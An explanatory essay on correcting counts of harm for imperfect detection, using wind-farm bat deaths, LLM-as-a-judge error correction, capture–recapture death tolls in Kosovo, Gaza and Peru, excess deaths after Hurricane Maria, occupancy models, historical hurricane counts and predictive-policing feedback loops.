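The Kawailoa wind farm, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, has 30 turbines and a permit to kill a limited number of endangered Hawaiian hoary bats. Tetra Tech monitors the farm for its owner and describes the results in its *Kawailoa Wind Project Habitat Conservation Plan FY 2025 Annual Report* (2025). Trained dogs and their handlers search around every turbine once a week. In the year to June 2025 they found 95% of 62 rats planted as stand-ins for bats, and a persistence trial with 60 rats showed that a carcass had a 74% chance of lasting until the next search. Combined with an allowance for bats that fell outside the searched ground, these figures gave a detection probability of 59%.

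Between November 2012 and June 2025, people found 43 dead bats, 41 of them in the search plots. The detection probability varied from about a third in some years to 79% in the best year. Dividing each year's finds in the plots by that year's probability and adding the results gives about 80 deaths. The software's 80% upper limit was 87. Tetra Tech added nine to that limit for young that would have died because their mothers did. The total of 96 is below the 115 allowed at the project's current permit tier.

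The figure of 87 also depends on an assumption about ultrasonic deterrents that the owner installed in 2019. Searches found 38 bats in the plots before then and three in the six years afterwards, so the consultants set the risk for the later years in the software to about a tenth of the earlier risk. The uncertainty interval for that fraction runs from about 3% to 27%. The estimate of 80 doesn't use this assumption, so the assumption probably matters less for past deaths than for the forecast to the end of the permit. Searchers found another bat between July and September 2025, according to Hawaii DLNR's *Evaluation of the Kawailoa Wind Project HCP Implementation During FY 2025* (2026).

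The same report shows how an upper limit can be wrong. Searchers had never found a Hawaiian petrel, a rare seabird, in the plots, and the software calculated an 80% upper limit of one death. But people had found two dead petrels outside the plots, in July 2017 and August 2018, which the software left out because it uses only finds from the planned searches. The searches had about a 20% chance of detecting a petrel in the first year and 25% in the second, so they had a 60% chance of missing both. The consultants used two as their estimate of direct deaths. An investigator who receives a tip about an incident outside her search frame should likewise raise any limit that the tip contradicts.

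The smaller Kahuku wind farm nearby has exceeded its permit, which allows 23 bat deaths, although people have found only 12 dead bats there. Tetra Tech's *Kahuku Wind Power Habitat Conservation Plan FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives an 80% upper limit of 24 direct deaths, before any allowance for young. Scavengers had taken 27 of 81 planted rats before the dogs could search for them. By December 2025 the estimate had reached 30 bats, including young, according to the Division of Forestry and Wildlife's *Evaluation of the Kahuku Wind Project Habitat Conservation Plan Implementation* (2026).

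A limit of 24 means there was roughly a one-in-five chance that the turbines had directly killed more than 24 bats by June 2025, so it doesn't prove that they had killed more than 23. Because the regulators chose the upper limit for enforcement, uncertainty counts against the company, which gives it a reason to search well. Counting only the bodies found would have rewarded poor searching. Both wind farms also trap mongooses, which helps carcasses last until the next search.

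Planted carcasses give misleading results if they differ from the carcasses being counted. Wilson, Hulka and Bennun (2022) note in *A review of raptor carcass persistence trials* that biologists seldom have enough dead raptors for trials, and that the birds they usually use instead often disappear sooner. If 45% of the substitutes last until the next search but 90% of raptors do, the estimate of raptor deaths will be twice the true number. Testers of a computer system would underestimate the number of break-ins if they planted only obvious ones, because the monitor would catch a larger share of those than of subtle ones.

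### Correcting for false positives

Monitors often flag records that involve no harm, a problem that seldom arises when counting dead bats under turbines. An investigator who knows a monitor's sensitivity and specificity can correct for both missed harm and false flags.

Let θ be the true share of harmful records, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The monitor flags a share Se of the harmful records and a share 1 − Sp of the harmless ones, so the share of all records that it flags is:

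p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a monitor flags 1.2% of records, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, so it wrongly flags 1% of harmless records. The true rate of harm is (1.2% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or about 0.25%. Among 100,000 records, about 250 are harmful. The monitor flags about 200 of those, along with nearly 1,000 harmless ones, so about five in six flags are false. An investigator who corrected only for missed harm would divide 1.2% by 80% and get 1.5%, about six times the true rate.

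The answer changes greatly with the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated share of harmful records | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | −0.38% (impossible) | – |
| 98.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.0% | 0.25% | 17% |
| 99.2% | 0.51% | 34% |
| 99.5% | 0.88% | 59% |
| 100% | 1.5% | 100% |

A change of 0.2 percentage points either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. An error in sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering sensitivity from 80% to 70% only raises the estimate from 0.25% to 0.29%.

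Measuring specificity accurately enough therefore takes many records known to be harmless. If a monitor flags ten of 1,000 such records, its specificity is probably between about 98.2% and 99.5%, a range that covers most of the table. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 records. Reading all 1,200 flagged records in the example would usually be less work. If careful readers confirm that about 200 of them are harmful, the investigator can divide by the 80% detection probability to estimate a total of 250 harmful records, without knowing the monitor's specificity.

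### When a language model is the judge

AI developers often use one language model to judge the output of another, because people can't read it all. The judge makes mistakes, so the share of outputs it marks as failures is usually wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes adjusting this share with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Researchers estimate both by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a smaller set of outputs, known as a calibration set. The paper also gives a confidence interval and a way to choose which kinds of output to label to narrow the interval.

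The correction works only if the judge does better than chance, meaning that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the sum is only slightly above 100%. If both are 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes a five-point error in the estimate.

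The same paper considers an alternative called PPI++. In its simplest form, it takes the failure rate that people found in the calibration set, then adds the judge's failure rate in the full set minus its rate in the calibration set. If people find failures in 2% of the calibration set, and the judge flags 3% of that set and 5% of the full set, the estimate is 2% + (5% − 3%) = 4%. Rogan–Gladen has the advantage that researchers can reuse one calibration set for several AI models, but only if the judge has the same error rates on each.

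*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether two items from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. The model judged 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (97%). If it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the corrected estimate would be negative, so the researchers set it to zero. That threshold is based on only three errors in 94 dissimilar pairs, and the true rate of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The researchers allowed for this uncertainty in their confidence intervals, and they acknowledge that the correction assumes the same error rates across all the pairs.

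In some studies the correction fails. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether products recommended by other models were in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, people had labelled only three titles as missing, so the researchers had almost no information about the judge's specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. They kept the uncorrected rates as their main result. On the labelled items, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was only four percentage points too low.

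*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked conversations in which AI agents carried out transactions for users. The judge flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for that batch is zero or less, whatever the judge's specificity.

The limit for null findings also fails when the judge can recognise only some types of defect. In the study's tests, it recognised about 20% of the types, not 20% of individual defects. If each defect independently had a 20% chance of being detected, finding none would be compatible with at most 13 defects, and the judge would miss all of 23 defects only 0.6% of the time. But if the judge can recognise one type in five and the batch contains only defects of the other four types, it will miss every defect, however many there are.

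## Estimating the total when the detection probability is unknown

If two sources have each compiled an incomplete list of the same cases, an investigator can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many cases each source missed, even if she has not measured the detection probability. This method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

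Suppose a hospital records 60 injuries from a dangerous product, the police record 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The hospital recorded 20 of the 50 police cases, or 40%. If it also recorded 40% of all cases, its 60 cases imply a total of 150. In general, if the lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases and share m of them, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The two lists contain 90 different people (60 + 50 − 20), so the formula implies that another 60 are on neither list.

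The typical error of this estimate is about 21 cases, even if all its assumptions hold. Most of the error comes from the overlap, the smallest of the three numbers. The estimate would have been 1,000 if the lists had shared three cases and 1,500 if they had shared two, and it could not have been calculated if they had shared none.

### What the two-list estimate assumes

The formula makes four assumptions. The population must be closed, meaning that both lists draw on the same set of cases. Whoever compares the lists must match the records correctly. The lists must be independent, so that being on one doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. And every case must have the same chance of being on a given list.

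The table shows what happens when matching or independence fails. The true total is 150 in every row.

| What happens | Hospital | Police | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 60 | 50 | 20 | 150 |
| Clerks miss five true matches | 60 | 50 | 15 | 200 |
| Clerks match five pairs of different people | 60 | 50 | 25 | 120 |
| The hospital refers ten more patients to the police | 60 | 60 | 30 | 120 |
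| Ten people who went to the hospital decide not to bother the police | 60 | 40 | 10 | 240 |

Anything that biases the overlap biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Misspelled names and missing birth dates usually hide true matches, so poor records tend to push the estimate up. Referrals from one source to another enlarge the overlap and push the estimate down.

The population isn't closed if the lists cover different periods. Suppose 50 injuries occur every three months, the hospital's list runs from January to June, and the police list runs from April to September. If each source records half the injuries in its period, each list has 50 cases. Only injuries from April to June can appear on both lists, and on average 12.5 of them will. The formula then gives an estimate of 200 injuries, although only 150 occurred in the nine months.

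Unequal chances of detection are harder to notice. Suppose there are 100 severe injuries and 100 mild ones, and each source independently records 60% of the severe ones and 10% of the mild ones. Each list then has 70 cases, and they share 37 (36 severe and one mild). The estimate is 132 instead of 200, because both sources mostly record severe injuries. If the hospital instead records 60% of the severe injuries and 10% of the mild ones, while the police do the reverse, the lists share only 12 cases and the estimate is 408.

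If the lists record severity, the investigator can estimate each group separately, which gives the correct total in both examples. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, uses a more general version of this method that requires the lists to be independent only among cases with the same recorded traits. This doesn't help with traits nobody recorded, such as a fear of officials that keeps some victims off every list.

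### Why a third list helps

A third list lets analysts check whether the first two are independent, at least among the cases on the third. Suppose an insurer has a list of 80 injuries from the same product. Of these, 10 are also on both the hospital's and the police's lists, 20 are on the hospital's list but not the police's, 10 are on the police's list but not the hospital's, and 40 are on neither.

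Of the insurer's cases, the hospital recorded 10 of the 20 that are on the police list, so the odds of a hospital record are 1 to 1. It recorded 20 of the 60 that are not on the police list, so the odds for those are 1 to 2. A case known to the police is therefore more likely to be known to the hospital, so the two-list estimate of 150 is probably too low.

The investigator can now correct for this. Of the 30 cases that the police have but the insurer does not, the hospital recorded ten, so the odds that the hospital recorded such a case are 1 to 2. If the odds are again half as high for cases unknown to the police, they are 1 to 4. The hospital recorded 20 cases that neither the police nor the insurer has, so about 80 cases are on no list. Adding the 130 known cases gives a total of about 210.

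This correction assumes that the hospital and police lists are linked in the same way among cases the insurer lacks as among cases it has. If the two lists were independent among the cases the insurer lacks, 40 cases would be on no list and the total would be 170. If the link were twice as strong among those cases, the total would be 290. Both totals fit the 130 known cases as well as the corrected total does, so no test of the lists can show which is correct.

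*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) argues that, however many lists there are, estimating the number of cases on no list requires an assumption about how those cases relate to the cases on at least one list. Statisticians call this an identifying assumption. Two models can fit the recorded cases identically and give totals that differ by any amount. Analysts often choose the model that fits best and pay little attention to the identifying assumption, so a good fit can give them unjustified confidence in the total.

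One example is the number of civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four lists together contain 4,400 victims. Three of the lists came from interviews by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, and the fourth came from exhumations.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues first assumed that the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists were independent. The two organisations had interviewed refugees in similar places, and neither had tried to include or exclude people who had spoken to other projects. The first list has 1,528 victims, the second has 685, and 108 appear on both, so the two-list formula gives an estimate of 9,691 victims, with a 95% interval of 8,074 to 11,308.

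They then estimated 16,941 deaths, with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579, using the standard assumption for four lists, which extends the one about the insurer. This assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and it is hard to judge whether it is plausible in a real war.

The lower figure is also uncertain. Human Rights Watch chose where to interview partly from reports of abuses, so a victim on its list may have been more likely to be on the other list too. Lists of human rights victims are often linked in this way. If the odds of being on the American Bar Association's list were 30% lower for victims whom Human Rights Watch had missed, the estimate would rise from 9,691 to 12,942. Two earlier surveys estimated 12,000 and 8,000 deaths, both with wide intervals, so they don't resolve the uncertainty.

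Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that researchers who can't justify an identifying assumption should not publish an estimate. That may be too strict when researchers can defend a range of assumptions, as in the Kosovo example. Worst-case bounds are rarely a useful alternative for death tolls, because a death toll may have no sensible maximum.

### Deaths from injury in Gaza

Gaza's Ministry of Health has published a count of violent deaths throughout the war that began on 7 October 2023. Critics have accused the ministry of inflating the count, while others have argued that the count misses many deaths because the war has damaged the hospitals that record them.

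Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) used capture–recapture to estimate deaths in Gaza in a study published in the *Lancet* in 2025. They compared hospital morgue records, an online survey in which people reported deaths, and obituaries on social media. According to LSHTM's *Gaza*, they estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury up to 30 June 2024 (95% interval 55,298 to 78,525), while Gaza's health ministry had reported 37,877.

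The official count was therefore 41% below the estimate, which means the estimate was 70% higher than the official count. The *Lancet*'s press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, incorrectly described the estimate as 41% higher.

The ministry ran both the morgue records and the online survey, so the lists may not be independent. If families whose relatives were already in the morgue records saw no need to fill in the survey, the overlap would be too small and a simple two-list estimate would be too high. Researchers can use the third list to allow for such links, but only by making the kind of assumption described above. The intervals from several plausible models of the same lists together ranged from 47,457 to 88,332.

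Scimex lists other possible errors. Names can be spelled or translated in different ways, which makes matching difficult. Some of the deaths on the hospital and survey lists may not have been caused by injury, which would make the estimate too high. The researchers also left out missing people, some of whom are probably dead, which would make the estimate too low.

A household survey provides a better check than another analysis of the ministry's records. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which interviewers went to 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. They asked who had lived in each household the day before the war and what had happened to each person. The answers covered 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently. After weighting the sample to match Gaza's pre-war population,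 the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths.

The two studies cover different periods, so the estimates can't be compared directly:

| | Three lists | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Period from 7 October 2023 | To 30 June 2024 | To 5 January 2025 |
| Deaths included | Traumatic injury | Killed in or because of the fighting |
| Missing people | Left out | Treated as alive |
| Estimate | 64,260 | 75,200 |
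| 95% interval | 55,298–78,525 | 63,600–86,800 |
| Official count for the period | 37,877 | 49,090 |
| Official count below the estimate by | 41% | 35% |

The last row is the fairest comparison in the table, but it depends on which official count the researchers used. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses figures from the UN's humanitarian office that add up to 45,541 reported deaths in Gaza by the end of 2024. That is about 3,500 fewer than the official figure the survey researchers used, which covers only five more days. The ministry may have later added earlier deaths to its records. Compared with the lower count, the survey implies that 39% of deaths were missing, which is even closer to the first study's 41%.

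Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues estimated 78,318 deaths by the end of 2024, with an interval from 70,614 to 87,504. Their estimate covers the period closest to the survey's, and they describe its agreement with the survey as "robust mutual validation". But they took their reporting rates from Jamaluddine's study, so their estimate isn't a third independent source. The agreement is evidence that those rates still held six months later.

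The survey has its own weaknesses. Interviewers couldn't enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed people who had fled from those places. If mortality was higher among those who stayed, the estimate could rise by 7% to 27%. One team recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths, and leaving out its interviews lowers the estimate to 64,100. Spagat and colleagues found no sign of bad data. They attribute the high number to where the team worked, which included heavily attacked areas and shelters that gave priority to bereaved families.

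They also estimated that 12,200 people were missing. If all of them were dead, the total would be about 87,400, though they consider that implausible. Both studies may also undercount families with no survivors, because nobody is left to answer an interviewer and there may be nobody to fill in an online form.

The two methods have different weaknesses, yet both estimate that the ministry missed more than a third of violent deaths. This is strong evidence against the claim that the ministry inflated the total, but weaker evidence for any exact figure, because both intervals are more than 20,000 deaths wide.

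Later counts also need to be compared with figures for the same period. *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* (2026) gives an official toll of more than 72,200 by 16 March 2026. That toll covers 14 more months of deaths than the survey's 75,200, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't show that the ministry has caught up.

### The dispute over Peru

From 1980 to 2000, Peruvian state forces fought the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had records of about 25,000 deaths, more of them attributed to the state than to the Shining Path. In 2003 the Commission estimated that about 69,000 people had been killed and that the Shining Path was responsible for the largest share (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003, *How many Peruvians have died*).

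The commission had its own testimonies and five other databases, but the other databases contained few killings by the Shining Path. The analysts divided the country into 59 regions, and in 50 of them the sources overlapped too little to estimate those killings directly. They therefore estimated the killings by all perpetrators together and subtracted a separate estimate of the state's killings. If a region had an estimated 100 killings in total and 60 by the state, they attributed the other 40 to the Shining Path and other groups.

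The economist Silvio Rendón objected to this method. In *Capturing correctly* (2019), he estimated each perpetrator's killings directly and allowed for records that didn't name a perpetrator. He estimated about 48,000 killings in total and attributed the larger share to the state.

Merging killings by different perpetrators can distort the total in the same way as merging severe and mild injuries. If the commission was better at finding Shining Path killings and the other databases were better at finding state killings, the merged lists will overlap too little and the total will be too high. Subtraction then adds the whole excess to the Shining Path's count. Rendón also argues that the method sometimes gives a negative number of killings.

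Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019), two of the original analysts, replied that Rendón's method had a worse problem. It could estimate Shining Path killings in only nine of the 59 regions, and Rendón applied the results to the other 50. A region qualified only if its lists overlapped enough, and lists overlap more when they already include most of the victims. The nine regions therefore probably had fewer unrecorded deaths than the rest.

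They tested this in Chungui, a district where an additional database had recorded many Shining Path killings. When they removed that database and applied Rendón's method to the others, they got an estimate of 206 deaths, with an interval from 204 to 208, although the records already contained 422 deaths.

They also had new evidence from a government census of victims. When they matched it to the commission's data, they found 17,687 known victims of the Shining Path. This was more than the 15,089 they attributed to Rendón's method, so they concluded that the estimate was impossible. However, *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), a post by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Ball works, gives Rendón's figure as 18,341, with an interval from 15,637 to 21,045. That figure is higher than the number of known victims.

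Rendón replied that the number of known victims, 17,687, was much closer to 18,341 than to the commission's figure of 31,331. This is a weak defence, because the number of known victims is only a minimum. If the total were 18,341, the two sources together would have recorded 96% of all victims, in a conflict where many people died in remote villages.

The overlap also suggests a total higher than 18,341. The commission's data contain 9,336 Shining Path victims, the census contains 12,442, and 4,091 are in both. If the total were 18,341, the census would include 68% of all victims, but it includes only 44% of those in the commission's data. The total could still be 18,341 if families who had testified to the commission tended to skip the census, or if the analysts missed many matches. They say, however, that they matched aggressively and found 619 duplicates that the census team had overlooked.

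Applying the two-list formula to these numbers gives about 28,400 victims. HRDAG published a simple two-list estimate of 32,691 and warned about independence, unequal chances and matching. Both estimates are much closer to the commission's figure than to Rendón's, but this doesn't prove the subtraction method was sound. Manrique-Vallier and Ball acknowledge several limitations in the original work and say they aren't defending its exact results.

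The disagreement is about how to estimate killings that only one source recorded. The commission's analysts relied on killings by the state, which were better documented, and Rendón relied on the few regions with enough overlap between sources. The 2003 data couldn't show which approach was more accurate. The census helped because it was separate from those data and included many Shining Path victims.

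*Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) later added the census as a seventh list and used a more flexible model, which sorts victims into hidden groups with different chances of being recorded. The model accounts for some of the differences in those chances, but Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues warn that models with many hidden groups may not determine the number of unrecorded cases without further assumptions.

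### Excess deaths after Hurricane Maria

Capture–recapture requires lists of identified cases, which may not exist when nobody can tell which cases the harm caused. Researchers can sometimes measure the total effect instead. They count all deaths in a period, whatever the cause, and subtract the number they would have expected without the disaster:

Excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

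Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and the official count of deaths stayed at 64 until the following August. The count usually included a death only if someone had attributed it to the storm on the death certificate. But the storm cut off electricity for months, which put people who depended on dialysis or oxygen machines at risk. If one of them died when the power failed, a doctor might record only kidney or lung disease.

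Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households in early 2018 for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018). They compared the death rate from the hurricane to the end of 2017 with the rate in the same months of 2016, and estimated 4,645 excess deaths (95% interval 793 to 8,498).

The interval was so wide because the households reported only 38 deaths after the hurricane, each of which represented more than 300 deaths on the island. The sample could easily have contained 12 more or 12 fewer by chance, which would have changed the estimate by nearly 4,000. Many news reports gave the 4,645 figure without the interval, which made it look far more precise than it was. Even so, the lowest figure in the interval was 12 times the official count.

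Puerto Rico's government commissioned a second estimate from George Washington University. The researchers used the island's death registrations, which included nearly all deaths even when the certificates gave the wrong cause. They used earlier years to predict how many people would normally have died, allowing for age, sex and season. In August 2018 they reported 2,975 excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, with an interval from 2,658 to 3,290. The government adopted that figure of 2,975 as its official toll.

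The second estimate covers two more months than the survey. The university's figure for the period up to the end of December was about 2,100, less than half the survey's central estimate but well inside its interval. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the estimate based on registrations is much more precise.

That precision depends on the expected number of deaths. About 8% of the population left Puerto Rico in the months after the hurricane, and the university's estimate of 2,975 allows for the fewer deaths expected in a smaller population. If the researchers had assumed that nobody left, they would have expected more deaths and found an excess of only about 1,200. The interval from 2,658 to 3,290 doesn't include uncertainty about which assumption is right, although ignoring the departures would clearly have been a mistake.

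The same calculation can separate indirect deaths from ordinary ones in a war. In Gaza, Spagat and colleagues estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths and subtracted the roughly 7,700 they would have expected in peacetime. This left 8,540 excess deaths, with an interval from 4,540 to 12,500. The interval allows for sampling error but not for error in the expected number.

An excess also can't show which individuals died because of the disaster, and it measures deaths caused minus deaths prevented. If fewer people drive after a storm, a fall in road deaths will offset some of the deaths from power cuts.

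The method works only when the harm is large compared with normal variation. Puerto Rico would normally have had roughly 14,000 deaths in those six months, and a count of that size typically varies by about 120 by chance alone. If the hurricane had killed only 64 people, the increase in registered deaths would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

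## Telling a pattern of harm from a pattern of detection

Investigators often want to know where harm is concentrated, whether it is increasing, or which company causes most of it. They can't tell from a map, trend or ranking of findings alone, because findings depend on both where harm occurs and where people were able to see it.

Suppose that 50 of a regulator's 100 waste sites leak, and that inspectors visit every site three times a year. If they have a 40% chance of noticing a leak on each visit, they miss it on all three visits 22% of the time (0.6³) and find about 39 of the leaking sites. The next year, bad weather cuts the chance per visit to 20%, so they miss 51% of the leaking sites and find about 24. The count falls by 38%, although the same 50 sites leaked in both years.

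Comparing the two years site by site doesn't help. The inspectors will miss about 20 of the 39 sites they found in the first year, and find about five they had missed. The regulator may then wrongly announce that 20 sites have stopped leaking and five have started. Ecologists can make the same mistake about animals. *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* warns that ignoring missed animals biases estimates of how often a species dies out at a site or colonises a new one.

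### What repeat visits can show

MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) proposed a way to separate harm from detection, now known as an occupancy model, in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*. The model uses each site's detection history, which lists a 1 for every visit that detected something and a 0 for every visit that didn't.

Let ψ be the probability that a site is affected, and p the chance of detecting harm on one visit to an affected site. A site with the history 0-1-0 must be affected, so its first and third visits were misses. The probability of this history is:

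ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

A site with the history 0-0-0 may be unaffected, or the inspectors may have missed the harm three times:

ψ × (1 − p)³ + (1 − ψ)

The analyst multiplies the probabilities for all the sites, and a computer finds the values of ψ and p that make the product as large as possible. For the waste sites, the average results would be:

| Visits that detected a leak | Sites in the first year | Sites in the second year |
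|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 76 |
| One | 22 | 19 |
| Two | 14 | 5 |
| Three | 3 | 0 |

In the first year, inspectors detected the leak on an average of 1.53 visits at each site where they found one. Only a 40% chance per visit produces that average. Three visits then find 78% of leaking sites, and 39 ÷ 0.78 is 50. In the second year the average is 1.23 visits, which implies a 20% chance per visit and again 50 leaking sites. The repeat visits show that detection fell and the number of leaking sites didn't. (Simply dividing 1.53 by three would give a 51% chance per visit, which is too high because it leaves out the sites where inspectors missed the leak every time.)

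MacKenzie and colleagues tried the model on volunteers' records from 29 wetlands in Maryland. Each visit took place after sunset, and a volunteer listened for frogs and toads for three minutes. Volunteers heard American toads at 34% of the wetlands, but the model estimated that toads lived at 49%. They heard the spring peeper, a small frog, at 83%, and the model's estimate was barely higher, at 85%. Raw counts would have exaggerated the difference between the two species. The toad estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

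The model can't separate presence from detection with only one visit per site. Twenty findings from single visits to 100 sites could mean 50 affected sites and a 40% chance of detection, or 100 affected sites and a 20% chance. A few visits help little if detection is poor. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, two visits per site gave reasonable estimates only when each had at least a 50% chance of detection, while with five visits the chance had to be about 30%. They advise caution when the model estimates that the species is at nearly every site, the chance of detection is below 15% and there are fewer than seven visits.

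The model also assumes that a site's status doesn't change between visits. If a leak starts just before the third visit, the history 0-0-1 looks like two missed detections, although there was no leak to find on the first two visits. The Peregrine Fund's *Applied Raptor Ecology* describes birds of prey that abandon a site when their nest fails halfway through a season, which can make the estimated number of occupied sites too high.

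False positives cause similar problems. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller et al., 2011) notes that researchers have paid less attention to them than to missed animals. Suppose inspectors also report a leak on 5% of visits to sound sites. They will wrongly list about seven sites as leaking, nearly all because of a single visit. The model treats the other visits to those sites as missed leaks, so its first-year estimate rises from 50 leaking sites to 63.

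### Storms that nobody saw

Investigators can't observe past events again, but they may know where observers were at the time. Before satellites, people learned of an Atlantic hurricane when it struck land or reached a ship. The official database lists more hurricanes in recent decades than in the late nineteenth century. Warmer seas could have made hurricanes more frequent, or observers could have missed more of them in the earlier period.

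In 2011 the climate scientists Vecchi and Knutson tested the second explanation using historical ship positions, in *Estimating Annual Numbers of Atlantic Hurricanes Missing from the HURDAT Database*. They laid the tracks of satellite-era hurricanes over the positions of ships in each year from 1878 to 1965. They counted a hurricane as detectable in a given year if its hurricane-force winds would have reached land, or if it would have come close enough to reporting ships at two of its six-hourly positions, with hurricane-force winds reaching a ship at least once. They used the modern hurricanes that would have gone undetected to estimate how many hurricanes were missed at the time.

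The estimated number of missed hurricanes fell from about three a year at the start to about 0.5 a year just before satellites. It rose briefly during both world wars, presumably because fewer ships were reporting. Without the correction, the annual count rose by a statistically significant 1.42 hurricanes per century. With the correction, it fell by 1.01 per century, which was not statistically significant. The corrected record therefore gives no clear evidence of a long-term change in either direction.

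Hurricanes that struck the United States provide a useful check because observers were least likely to miss storms near land. The number of these hurricanes shows no significant trend. In the uncorrected data, the share of Atlantic hurricanes reaching the United States has fallen sharply since 1878, and hurricane activity in the eastern Atlantic, far from the American coast, has greatly increased. Both trends almost disappear once the data are corrected for missed storms.

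Vecchi and Knutson's correction assumes that captains didn't steer away from hurricanes. If captains did, ships missed more hurricanes than the method allows for. The start date also matters. Slides from GFDL, the US government laboratory where both scientists worked, show that the corrected trend for tropical storms, a category that includes weaker systems, is not significant when measured from 1878 but is significant when measured from 1900.

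Other researchers disagreed about the size of the undercount. Mongabay's *Historical records of Atlantic hurricanes are accurate says study* (2007) describes a model that predicts storm numbers from climate conditions. The model's results suggested that the historical counts were only slightly too low and that storms had recently become more frequent. The model assumes that the relationship between climate and storm numbers stayed the same, while the ship method assumes that old storms behaved much like modern ones.

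### Cloud over the Amazon

Cloud can delay findings to a later month as well as hide them. Brazil's space research institute, INPE, runs a system called DETER that finds deforestation in satellite images and sends alerts to the environmental enforcement agency. Cleared land stays cleared, so an image can reveal it after the cloud has gone. INPE's *Classes*, which defines the alert types, includes areas that cloud hid until some time after they were cleared.

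Suppose that loggers clear 100 square kilometres every month, and that each month's cloud falls at random:

| Month | Area hidden by cloud | Cleared that month (km²) | Cleared earlier but not yet seen (km²) | Alerts (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70% | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| February | 70% | 100 | 70 | 51 |
| March | 20% | 100 | 119 | 175 |
| April | 20% | 100 | 44 | 115 |

A newspaper could report a collapse in deforestation in January and a surge in March, although the rate of clearing hadn't changed. The four-month total is much less misleading, because alerts covered 371 of the 400 square kilometres cleared. Comparing only places with clear skies in both February and March wouldn't fix the monthly figures. The February images would also show clearings that cloud had hidden in January, so deforestation would seem to fall in March.

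In August 2009, satellites could observe 83% of the Amazon, according to MundoGEO's *DETER confirms 498km2 of deforestation in Amazon state* (2009). INPE's staff advised against comparing one month or year with another because cloud cover varies and the satellites' resolution is limited.

Cloud may also affect deforestation itself. Enforcement officers go where the alerts are, so they are less likely to visit places under cloud. In *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023) used chance variation in cloud cover to estimate how much enforcement reduces deforestation. If loggers clear more when officers stay away, a cloudy period could have fewer alerts and more deforestation than a clear one.

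### Searching where harm turned up before

If an investigator searches where earlier searches found harm and then uses the new findings to decide where harm is most common, the first search can determine the answer, even though searching there seems sensible.

Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and each police patrol detects four. The police chief happens to send six patrols north and four south, so they find 24 offences in the north and 16 in the south. If she then assigns each month's patrols in proportion to the previous month's findings, she will keep sending six north and four south. The north will have 60% of the recorded offences every month, which will seem to confirm her choice. If she instead sends all ten patrols each month to the district with more recorded offences, the north will have 464 after twelve months and the south will still have 16.

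Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in *To predict and serve?* (2016) by feeding drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into the published algorithm behind PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reported that the records showed about 200 times more arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere. But HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* cited estimates from public health data suggesting that drug use was much more widespread than the arrests. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to Black and Latino neighbourhoods that the police already patrolled heavily.

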